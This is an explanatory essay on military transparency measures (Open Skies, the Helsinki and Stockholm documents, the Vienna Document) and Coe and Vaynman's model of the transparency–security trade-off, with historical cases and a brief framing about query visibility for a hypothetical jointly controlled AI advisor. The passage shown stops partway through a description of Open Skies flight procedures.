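# Arms control transparency measures and hidden military advantage: Open Skies, the Vienna Document, and lessons for a shared AI advisor

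## What are military transparency measures, and what are they meant to prevent?

Military transparency measures are obligations that states accept to let other states see their armed forces or military activities. A government may have to declare how many troops and tanks it keeps and where, announce a large exercise weeks ahead, invite foreign officers to watch it, or admit inspectors and unarmed foreign aircraft. The best-known measures developed in Europe towards the end of the Cold War, among NATO members, members of the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) and the neutral states between them. An earlier example is the yearbook of armaments that the League of Nations published between the world wars. World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe* notes that the last edition appeared in the summer of 1940, while the German army was invading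 France.

States that cannot see each other's military preparations have reason to assume the worst. Arms improve a state's prospects in war, and so strengthen its bargaining position in disputes short of war. A state that arms in secret may gain this advantage before anyone has moved to match it. Vaynman, an American political scientist, points out in *Enemies in Agreement* that a state that wrongly counts on mutual restraint, and so fails to match a rival, can end up worse off than if it had bought the weapons. So even a government with no plans to attack its neighbours buys arms as a precaution. The neighbours see the arms but not the motive, and they buy more too. Scholars call this the security dilemma. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a review of the theory, sets out the usual view that the dilemma is worst where attacking is easier than defending, because striking first then brings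 a large advantage and waiting is dangerous. Arming is also expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output.

Transparency measures are supposed to prevent hidden military advantage, which is a gain in military strength or readiness that works because rivals do not learn of it in time to respond. How much time they have depends on how quickly the gain can be made. A fleet takes years to build, so a rival who learns of it in the second year has lost little, but armoured divisions massing on a border may leave only days to respond.

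### Surprise attack, concealed build-up, secret programme

A surprise attack uses forces that everyone already knows about. The attacker hides only the forces' movements and what they are about to do, and a military exercise is the natural cover. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, explains in an article for the OSCE (the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe) that the first European rules were meant to address the worry that recurrent large manoeuvres could turn into an attack or conceal preparations for one.

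In a concealed build-up, a state acquires more of a familiar type of weapon than its rivals believe it has, or than a treaty permits. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Germany and Japan both cheated this way on arms limits they had accepted between the wars.

A secret weapons programme seeks a weapon that rivals do not think the state has, typically a nuclear, chemical or biological one. Its signs are laboratories and plants rather than massed troops, and much of the important work happens indoors, which makes it hard to detect. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), President Dwight Eisenhower admitted that American experts had found no inspection method that could confirm nuclear weapons had been eliminated or establish what a state really spent on arms.

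A measure that catches one of these may be useless against another. For example, three weeks' notice of a tank exercise doesn't reveal what weapons a laboratory is developing. The early European measures dealt mostly with surprise attack, so evidence that they worked against it would not by itself show that disclosure stops secret weapons research.

### Duties to disclose, limits on weapons, and ways of watching

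A military transparency measure lets a state have as many weapons as it likes, provided other states can see them, whereas a weapons limit caps how many it may have. The usual term in European diplomacy is confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM), which covers transparency and contact measures that do not themselves limit weapons but are meant to show that military activity is not preparation for attack. Vaynman counts both limits and transparency measures as arms control, following a definition that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin proposed in 1961, because both are military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely or less costly. Limits generally need some means of checking compliance, but states can disclose military information without agreeing to any limits. Whether disclosure is useful on its own has been disputed since 1955.

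States can monitor each other unilaterally or cooperatively. Unilateral monitoring relies on satellites, spies and intercepted signals, and does not need the rival's cooperation. Treaties call the technical part of it "national technical means". Cooperative monitoring includes inspections, overflights and data exchanges, and needs the watched state's consent. States do not need cooperative monitoring where unilateral monitoring is good enough. Coe and Vaynman argue that the most successful arms limits of the interwar years covered only capital ships (the largest warships) because espionage could verify those limits, and that most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons each side could monitor from outside.

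States avoid cooperative transparency measures because information that proves compliance can also help a rival to fight or outarm the state that reveals it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting the other side in, but an inspector who comes to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it.

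### How detection deters

Suppose a government has promised restraint but is considering secretly doubling its tank force. The tanks cost the same whether or not anyone notices. If nobody notices until they are ready, the government gains leverage over its neighbours. If a neighbour finds out halfway, it can build tanks of its own, impose sanctions or even attack first, and it will withdraw whatever it was offering in return for restraint. The government then has little to show for the money it spent. Monitoring therefore has to make early discovery likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk, even if cheating remains possible. Vaynman notes that more intrusive monitoring makes detection both more likely and faster, and speed matters because a government caught late can keep what it gained by cheating.

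The argument also assumes that somebody will respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that were generally true, a government that cheated could expect no consequences even if it was caught, and detection would deter very little. The claim is too sweeping, since *Closing the Open Skies* (Kertysova, 2021) records that the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Open Skies Treaty and left it in 2020. But governments may still fail to act on the evidence inspectors give them, which is a weakness in the theory.

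Transparency can also let a state show its neighbours that it is not planning an attack, which gives them less reason to arm out of fear. This was much of the idea's appeal when Eisenhower first proposed it to the Soviet Union.

### From Geneva in 1955 to the Open Skies Treaty

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the Soviet, British and French leaders, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The declared aim of the plan, which became known as Open Skies, was to protect against surprise attack, and it did not remove any weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records the reasoning discussed a week later. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles believed that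 no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping destruction in return, so a plan that made surprise impossible could prevent such a war. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson added that the plan would reduce fear, because each side would know where the other's forces were.

The United States had partly competitive motives for proposing Open Skies. Boulden (1990), in *Open Skies*, traces the proposal to a panel of experts who believed that the United States was ahead in most kinds of military strength but might lose its lead within five years. They wanted an offer that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If it was not, Washington could spend heavily to stay ahead. Boulden writes that the proposal was also meant to lift the secrecy around Soviet military activity. The formal terms were equal, but the Soviet Union had more to lose because it kept more secret.

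The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, at first said that the proposal had merit. That evening Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower at the buffet that he disagreed. In his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), the American diplomat Bohlen described the reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would merely let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, while armaments stayed as they were. In his memoirs, which Boulden quotes, Eisenhower wrote that Khrushchev called the plan a "bald espionage plot". Two weeks later Bulganin gave the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, a different reason. He said that aerial photography would not work because the two countries were so vast that one could conceal anything in them.

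Soviet leaders objected both that the flights would reveal too much and that they would reveal too little. These objections are compatible, because aerial photographs can show an enemy where every airfield is and still miss anything deliberately hidden. Perhaps the Soviet leaders were also acting partly in bad faith.

Another twenty years passed before the two blocs agreed on any general duty of this kind in Europe. In 1975, 35 states adopted *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE, later the OSCE). They promised to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead. This figure is a notification threshold, the size of force or exercise above which a state must inform the others. The promise was political rather than legally binding, inviting observers was voluntary, and the rule reached only 250 kilometres into Soviet territory.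 Such limits encourage displacement, moving an activity to a place, size or category that the disclosure rule does not cover. An army could exercise 300 kilometres inside the Soviet border, or with 24,000 troops, without notifying anyone. Richter counts 72 large manoeuvres that states announced between 1975 and 1986. Foreign observers attended 47 of them, under narrow restrictions.

The Stockholm Document of September 1986 was a good deal tougher. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) gives the terms:

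- States had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if these were organised as a division or as two or more brigades or regiments.
- They had to invite observers from all participating states once an exercise reached 17,000 troops.
- Activities of more than 75,000 troops were forbidden unless the state had forecast them two years ahead.
- The rules now covered the whole European part of the Soviet Union, as far as the Urals, and a state could not refuse an inspection.

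Snap exercises, which are called without advance notice to the troops taking part, were an exception. A state had to announce them only when the troops began to move. Richter points out that this exception was limited, because no activity above 40,000 troops could go ahead unless it was already in the annual calendar. The document restricted how large a force a state could assemble without warning, but it did not cap the size of an army. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, judged that no state could now mass forces without prompt accountability and on-site inspection, and that this reduced the risk of surprise attack, which was already remote but still significant.

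The effect of the rules themselves is harder to judge. According to the State Department, the talks were stuck until late summer 1986, when Moscow signalled that it would accept inspectors on its soil. Richter links the progress at Stockholm to Mikhail Gorbachev's reform of Soviet policy and concludes that the early measures could take hold only once tensions were generally easing. If so, openness was at least partly a result of better relations, which makes it hard to treat the calm that followed as proof that openness works.

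The CSCE states adopted the first Vienna Document, which built on the Stockholm rules, on 17 November 1990, according to a later version of the text reproduced by IFSH (1997), a German peace research institute. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) describes it as a politically binding arrangement for inspections and exchanges of data. In the same year, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact concluded the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which limited the main weapons of a large ground offensive. The Arms Control Association stresses that later amendments to the Vienna Document were never meant to replace the treaty.

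President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea on 12 May 1989, when he invited the members of both alliances to open their skies to each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal* reports that he presented the flights as a complement to existing surveillance satellites. This time Moscow agreed to negotiate. According to *Treaty on Open Skies*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation, governments signed the treaty on 24 March 1992, but it took effect only on 1 January 2002. It lets members make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year, and an active quota, the number it may make.

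This history bears on a proposal for a shared AI advisor, a highly capable AI system that several states would jointly control and that would answer questions from any of them. A member could privately ask it how to get past another member's air defences, or how to develop a weapon before the others could respond, and so gain a hidden military advantage. One proposed remedy is a query-visibility rule, which would let all members see every question and answer. No such arrangement exists, so there is no direct evidence of how the rule would work, and the arms control record can support only inferences about it.

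## When does being watched deter secret arming, and when does it block agreement?

The risk of early discovery can deter a state from arming in secret, but the transparency–security trade-off gives it a reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of this trade-off to work out when a state will accept enough monitoring to reassure its rival and when it will refuse it and arm.

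Coe and Vaynman's model extends an older puzzle about war. Because fighting is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that rational leaders can miss such a settlement for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep the bargain. Arming is costly too, so arms races pose the same puzzle. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat on any limit, explains too little. A state can show a rival that a factory is empty more easily than it can show how determined it is. If fear of cheating were the whole problem, states could solve it by letting inspectors in, but they rarely do.

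### A bargain between an armer and a monitor

The model has two states that disagree over some set of issues. One of them, the armer, can try to build a new weapon or a larger force, and the other, the monitor, wants to prevent this. They deal with each other over an endless series of short periods. Each period runs as follows:

1. The monitor either takes costly action against the armer or offers a division of the disputed issues. Costly action could be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of its own.
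2. The armer decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict and ends the game.
3. If it has accepted, the armer decides whether to invest in arms. The monitor does not see this decision directly.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, because the armer wants to use its new strength as leverage. If it fails, the monitor may still detect the attempt. The monitor can miss a real attempt but never raises a false alarm.

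"Conflict" here means either an arms race or a war, since both are expensive ways for the monitor to protect its position. The table lists the symbols and their values in a worked example. The values satisfy the model's assumptions but do not describe any real pair of states.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight that each state gives to the next period, compared with the present one | 0.9 |
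| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value of the disputed issues over all periods, if nobody arms or fights | 10 |
| k | What it costs the armer to invest for one period | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment succeeds | 10% or 20% |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| V | What the armer can expect if there is no deal | 1.5 |
| S | Surplus from a deal: the total value, minus what the monitor (6.5) and the armer (1.5) would get without one | 2 |
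| W | What the armer can expect from conflict once it has the new arms | 9.5 |
| M | What the monitor can expect from conflict while the armer is open to monitoring | 6.5 or more |

Without a deal, the armer stays closed and invests, and the monitor either tolerates this or takes costly action. With the values in the table, the monitor acts at once because waiting would be worse. The two states then get 6.5 and 1.5 out of a possible 10. The armer stays closed because openness would help the monitor fight it. It is not trying to hide its arming, which the monitor takes for granted, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix.

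A deal would save the 2 units that conflict destroys. The armer promises not to arm, and in return the monitor offers better terms than it otherwise would. If the monitor catches the armer investing, it withdraws those terms and the two states are back where they were. With unilateral monitoring alone, such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from being armed times the chance that the investment succeeds, minus the cost of investing. The left-hand side is the most the armer stands to lose. The monitor can reward good behaviour with at most S, and the armer forfeits this reward if the investment succeeds, which everyone then knows, or if it fails and the monitor detects the attempt. Gains and penalties both arrive a period later, so δ appears on each side.

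With a 10% chance of success per period, the temptation in the example is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.62. The threatened loss is 0.9 × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), where τ is the share of attempts the monitor detects, and it reaches 0.62 when τ is about 27%. If the chance of success is 20%, the temptation rises to 1.34 and the monitor has to detect about 68% of attempts. If spies and satellites catch half of all attempts, the monitor needs inspectors only when the chance of success is 20%.

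Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of openness the transparency requirement. It rises with the speed of arming and with the advantage the new arms would bring. They expect a ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because secret cheating on a ban would shift the balance of power more. Detection is harder when a military item resembles a civilian one, so warships should be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar effect.

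### The ceiling on openness

Where unilateral monitoring falls short of the floor, the armer can raise τ by accepting cooperative monitoring. But this may raise M as well. Some inspectors may be spies, who can recruit informants or pick out targets for an air strike. The monitor may then prefer to attack while it can still see inside. The armer has an escape of its own, which is to shut the gates first and then race for the weapon openly. A deal has to be worth more to each side than these alternatives, and that is possible only if

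1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 is the value of the present period, which the two states divide before either can break the deal. The next term, δM, is what the monitor could get by turning to conflict in the following period. The remaining terms are what the armer could get by closing itself off and investing. If the sum exceeds the total value available, no division of the issues can keep both states in the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the need to stay within that total the security requirement. It limits how much militarily useful information a state can reveal by being open.

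In the example, if arming has a 10% chance of success per period, inspections can raise the monitor's conflict value from 6.5 to about 7.8 before the deal fails. If the chance is 20%, the limit is about 7.0. The limit is lower because racing for the weapon is a better option for the armer, so it demands better terms to stay in the deal. That leaves less to offer the monitor to keep it from attacking.

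The minimum detection rate also rises when openness is risky. Suppose that inspections raise M to 7.0 and reduce the armer's own prospects in a conflict from 1.5 to 1.2. The surplus shrinks to 1.8, so the armer has less to lose by cheating. The necessary detection rate rises from 27% to 33% in the slower case, and from 68% to 83% in the faster one. Fast arming thus makes agreement harder because it requires more openness while making openness harder to accept. The main model lets only one state arm, but the appendix extends it to two states that can both arm and inspect each other. In that version, a severe enough trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

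Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors could learn only whether the armer was arming, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This holds even for a decisive weapon that a state could build quickly, which one would expect to be the hardest to control. They reason that perfect monitoring would reveal cheating as soon as it began. The monitor might respond slowly and badly, but no more so than if the armer had armed without a deal. The deal therefore leaves neither side militarily worse off, and both save money.

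The proof assumes that little arming can happen in a single period. In the worked example, even certain detection is not enough once the chance that arming succeeds exceeds about 26% per period. The attempt may already have succeeded by the time the monitor learns of it, so the monitor would have done better to act beforehand. The result is therefore most reliable for arms that take a long time to build relative to the interval between inspections, and it does not cover a state that could finish a weapon between two visits.

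In practice inspectors do learn other things, and how much they learn depends on what they have to look at and what else the state keeps in the same place. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, requires visits to a few large reactors and enrichment plants. Under a ban on turning such material into bombs, inspectors might have to search many military bases, since the work is small in scale and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think the same consideration shaped the nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for thorough monitoring at reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. A country with a free press and privately owned factories also has fewer secrets for inspectors to come across than one whose army runs the factories and keeps the government in power.

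### Iraq, interwar navies and Cold War missiles

If the model is right, states should limit arms without inspectors wherever unilateral monitoring is good enough. Elsewhere, they should reach agreement only if inspectors would learn little beyond whether a state is complying.

Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is Coe and Vaynman's example of complete failure. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing UN inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence of guilt. Outside intelligence could not settle the matter. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and for years afterwards it concealed most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. To prove it had disarmed, Iraq would therefore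 have had to let inspectors go almost anywhere, including Saddam's palaces, where he lived and which were large enough to hide serious weapons work. Inspectors would also have needed access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam.

Saddam had good reason to worry about such visits, because the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the obstruction was at the palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. No weapons were left there to protect, so this pattern is good evidence that the regime was protecting itself. Gregory Koblentz, whose research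 Coe and Vaynman use for this case, found no evidence for the explanation given in many accounts, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, and plenty against it.

The case fits the model less well on the American side. Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know how dangerous openness is for the arming state, but they also report that Washington was largely unaware of Saddam's difficulty. Part of the failure was therefore that American officials thought the regime was guarding weapons when it was guarding its leader. Knowing why Saddam feared inspections might not have saved them, because Washington would still have been trying to overthrow him. That aim also makes it hard to accept Coe and Vaynman's claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off, since the claim assumes that verified disarmament would have satisfied Washington.

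Between the world wars, the great powers limited the number and size of large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the powers did not think this mattered. By contrast, a country with conscription could expand its army very fast, and a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers.

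Inspectors could have checked limits on land and air forces. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision had worked. But Britain would not accept similar inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty noted that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers were particularly worried about France, because Britain had guaranteed French security against a German attack in the Treaty of Locarno, and inspections would have shown the French how little that guarantee was worth. The Americans feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

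The Americans feared what the model describes, that the monitor would learn how to fight the armer better. The British fear was somewhat different, because France was a partner and Britain was afraid of losing France's confidence. Coe and Vaynman found little support for the rival explanation of the whole pattern, that governments wanted to limit only offensive weapons, in the conference transcripts and the British and American internal papers. Governments raised the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

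Coe and Vaynman compare two Cold War attempts to cap long-range nuclear forces. In 1964 the United States proposed a "Freeze" that would have held both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want them either, since visitors to the production plants might learn about U.S. warheads. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) succeeded in 1972 without inspectors because the United States now trusted its satellites to count Soviet weapons. (The appendix dates it to 1979, the year of SALT II, so the interval between the two attempts was shorter than Coe and Vaynman suggest.) The satellites could reliably observe launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. That choice supports Coe and Vaynman's argument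 better than the agreement itself does, because warmer relations might explain why the superpowers agreed on something, but hardly why they chose to count silos. However, the appendix also mentions that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. If that was the decisive objection, better satellites would not have saved the proposal.

The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) saw a similar change, this time towards inspections. The missiles were small and moved on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. As an agreement came closer, Washington realised it could not accept its own proposal.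 Officials called it the "Fruit Loops" plan, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded entry to a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA favoured giving up inspections altogether.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American engineers found a way to reduce what inspectors would learn. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 came out of the same factory and had identical first stages. With a type of X-ray scanner at the factory exit, inspectors could measure the second stage through the closed canister and tell whether a banned missile was leaving, without seeing how the permitted one worked. Continuous monitoring covered only one production site on each side. The negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that it could not hide enough to matter. Soviet officials remained touchy about the scanner and later complained that its images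 were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

Soviet leaders had by then changed their minds about how much inspections would harm them. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, shortly before the Stockholm agreement, the chief of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganised and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman take this to mean that inspections threatened the generals' reputation rather than the country's security. Yet they treat Britain's depleted stocks in 1932, which were also a hidden weakness, as a grave security risk. The two cases may have differed, but the evidence for this is largely what leaders believed at the time. If Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the treaty for other reasons, he would have been more willing to believe that the inspections were harmless.

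Such case studies can show that officials had the trade-off in mind before they knew how the talks would end. In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal things but would also expose more American secrets. Case studies can also test simpler explanations. Habit or ideology alone cannot explain why Moscow rejected inspections elsewhere, because it accepted them under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they posed no threat to its other forces.

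The cases are much weaker evidence of how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman picked them for variety, not at random, and judged the severity of the trade-off partly from what decision-makers said. Public statements are especially unreliable. For example, Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. Internal Soviet records are scarcer than American ones. The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much money states would have saved if inspections had been safe.

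### When states prefer to show, and when they prefer to keep rivals guessing

Coe and Vaynman assume that what inspectors discover can never help the inspected state in a conflict. They argue in a footnote that, even without inspectors, a state would have revealed any fact whose disclosure helped it. Work by two other political scientists suggests that the choice to reveal information is often less simple.

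*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once the enemy knows about them. A method of finding submarines may be one, whereas a new tank still works if the enemy has heard of it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would develop countermeasures, such as making the boats quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain even part of its tracking ability.

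A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* examines a puzzle that Thomas Schelling noticed in the Korean War. China sent its troops into North Korea so secretly that it achieved complete tactical surprise, but it gave up any chance that the sight of them would persuade the UN forces to stop. Merely announcing a secret capability does not solve the problem, because the rival may think it is a bluff, and proving that the capability exists may teach the rival how to defeat it.

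Governments do sometimes reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that in a long peacetime competition they are more likely to do so when the capability can potentially be duplicated and the rival may not manage an effective response. Their earlier article gives examples. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States made public its intercepts of Soviet air defence communications, which showed that Moscow's account was a lie. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist the expensive changes needed to block it. By contrast, East German intelligence sources described an American programme for disrupting Soviet military command systems, Canopy Wing, which the United States kept secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weak points fairly easily.

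Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state need not choose between revealing and concealing a weapon, because it can show what the weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long (2017) had already described a similar case from the 1980s, in which the United States let the Soviets see that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. They write that by 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes adds that total secrecy has a drawback unrelated to deterrence, because forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

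This weakens Coe and Vaynman's footnote, which assumes that a state can reveal a helpful fact by itself and be believed. If rivals would dismiss the claim as a bluff, an inspection might help the inspected state, because an officer who has seen a well-manned base will report it. Openness never has this benefit in Coe and Vaynman's model. But the governments Green and Long study choose what to show and when. A general right of inspection removes that choice, and it does the most damage to capabilities that are unique and easy to counter. Green and Long's findings therefore support the trade-off in the cases where it is sharpest, even if they show that disclosure doesn't always hurt the state that discloses.

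*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) poses a more direct challenge. In its model, two states begin with no secrets from each other. Each decides how much military capacity to build, then they bargain, and they fight if bargaining fails. The outcome of the war depends only on those capacities, so knowing the rival's strength does not help either side fight better. Even so, across a large class of such models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, although this creates a risk of war. One explanation is that a rival that knows a state's exact strength can offer it the minimum it would accept, while a rival that has to guess may offer more to be safe.

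This appears to contradict the result that states will always reach a deal when inspectors learn nothing that would help in a fight. Coe and Vaynman reply that earlier theories, in which they include this one, produce arming only because they leave out the possibility of a monitored agreement. That is a fair criticism of the older models, but Coe and Vaynman also make their own case easier by assuming that the arming state can conceal only whether it is investing, and that it announces any success at once. Real military strength is a matter of degree, and a state may benefit for years if a rival overestimates its stocks of tanks or ammunition.

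The historical cases don't settle which account is right. Britain's refusal to reveal its depleted stocks fits both, because the Admiralty worried about vulnerability and about losing a reputation for strength that its stocks didn't justify. The INF Treaty is weak evidence that states will reveal their exact strength when they get enough in return, because both sides had agreed to destroy the missiles it covered and so had little to gain from keeping their number uncertain.

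Coe and Vaynman propose a remedy that might help on either account, which is to give a third party full access but have it report only whether a state is complying. The rival would learn nothing about targets, and the state's exact strength could remain uncertain as long as it stayed within the limit. The INF scanner did something similar at a single factory, with a machine instead of a neutral inspector. But both sides have to trust the third party to stay neutral and not leak, and the United States had reportedly penetrated the UN commission that was supposed to play that role in Iraq.

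## How did Open Skies flights work, and what did they show?

The INF scanner let inspectors check one thing at one factory exit, while the Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph any point on each other's territory. No neutral third party filtered what they learned. The negotiators instead made this tolerable by limiting the cameras' resolution, requiring several days' notice to the host state and letting it put its own officers on board.

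*The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), a history published by the US Defense Department, describes how the two sides arrived at these limits. In 1990 the NATO governments wanted cameras with a resolution of 15 centimetres, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted nothing finer than 30. Moscow also wanted all members to share the images, because it expected Western states to use their better technology to gather intelligence. The American negotiators objected that sharing would encourage countries to improve their camouflage. The worry makes sense, since a state that sees photographs of its own bases finds out which of its hiding places worked. The Soviet Union also demanded the "taxi option", which lets the host insist that visitors use an aircraft it supplies. The final treaty largely followed the Soviet position on all these points, but Moscow agreed to open its whole territory.

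### From the request to the take-off

To make an observation flight, a state (the observer) must hold a quota for that calendar year for flights over the state it wants to observe (the host). It notifies the host and all other members at least 72 hours before its team arrives. According to the treaty text, the notice must identify the aircraft, list the name, birth date and passport number of everyone on the team, and give the approximate length of the flight. It does not have to give the route. The host has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice.

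The aircraft arrives with its sensors under covers that open only from the outside, so the crew cannot take photographs on the way in. The host's technicians may then spend up to eight hours checking that the aircraft and sensors match those the members have certified.

Members enforce the resolution limit through certification. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still show up as separate. A camera picks up finer detail the lower it flies, so the limit sets a minimum height for each camera. In the test described in the annexes, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*, the aircraft photographs a target made of bars. The width of the narrowest bar that analysts can make out is the camera's resolution at that height. During an observation flight, the aircraft may not go so low that the resolution becomes finer than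 30 centimetres. If the host is still suspicious, it can ask for a demonstration flight over such a target beforehand.

Video cameras have the same 30-centimetre limit. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, which detect heat, and three metres for radar, which works through cloud and at night. The aircraft may not carry equipment for intercepting radio or other electronic signals. At 30 centimetres, Clear and Block write, an analyst can distinguish types of aircraft but not the exact make or model, even after enhancing the picture. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019), an article in favour of keeping the treaty, describes the standard as good enough to tell a tank from a truck. So the cameras could show how many armoured vehicles were at a base without revealing much about how they worked. The resolution limits ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off only crudely, and they do not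 hide a base's location from someone who may later want to bomb it.

The observer submits its route only after it has arrived, and at least 24 hours before the flight begins. The host then has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It may propose changes because of the weather, the state of the airfields or a breach of the treaty's rules on routes, but no change may put any part of its territory beyond observation. If the host has declared airspace dangerous, such as over a missile range, it can halt the dangerous activity or suggest another height, route or time, but the observer must still be able to see the area. Clear and Block stress that the host cannot refuse on grounds of national security and that observers may fly even over the White House. Bell and Wier report that in August 2017 a Russian aircraft flew near the White House, the Capitol and the Pentagon, through airspace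 that had been mostly closed since September 2001.

If the two sides cannot agree on a route within eight hours, the observer may cancel the flight without using its quota, but must then explain its decision to all members. The aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty, a rule that later caused a dispute over Georgia.

A host could get around the rule on open territory by placing its airfields so that remote regions were out of range. The annexes therefore require that no point on the mainland be farther from an Open Skies airfield than 35% of the maximum flight distance, which leaves enough range to fly there and back. In Russia the maximum was 5,000 to 6,500 kilometres, depending on the airfield, compared with 660 in Bulgaria. The cameras may photograph up to 50 kilometres on either side of the flight path, so a single flight could photograph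 at most about 4% of Russia's area.

### On board and afterwards

The host may put two monitors and an interpreter on the observer's aircraft, plus one monitor for each sensor control station. Small aircraft on short flights may carry fewer. The monitors can move around the aircraft, including the flight deck, listen to its radio and record when each sensor is running. The crew must fly straight between the declared points and may not circle. An American interpretation of the treaty, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, is that the aircraft may pass over the same point no more than twice.

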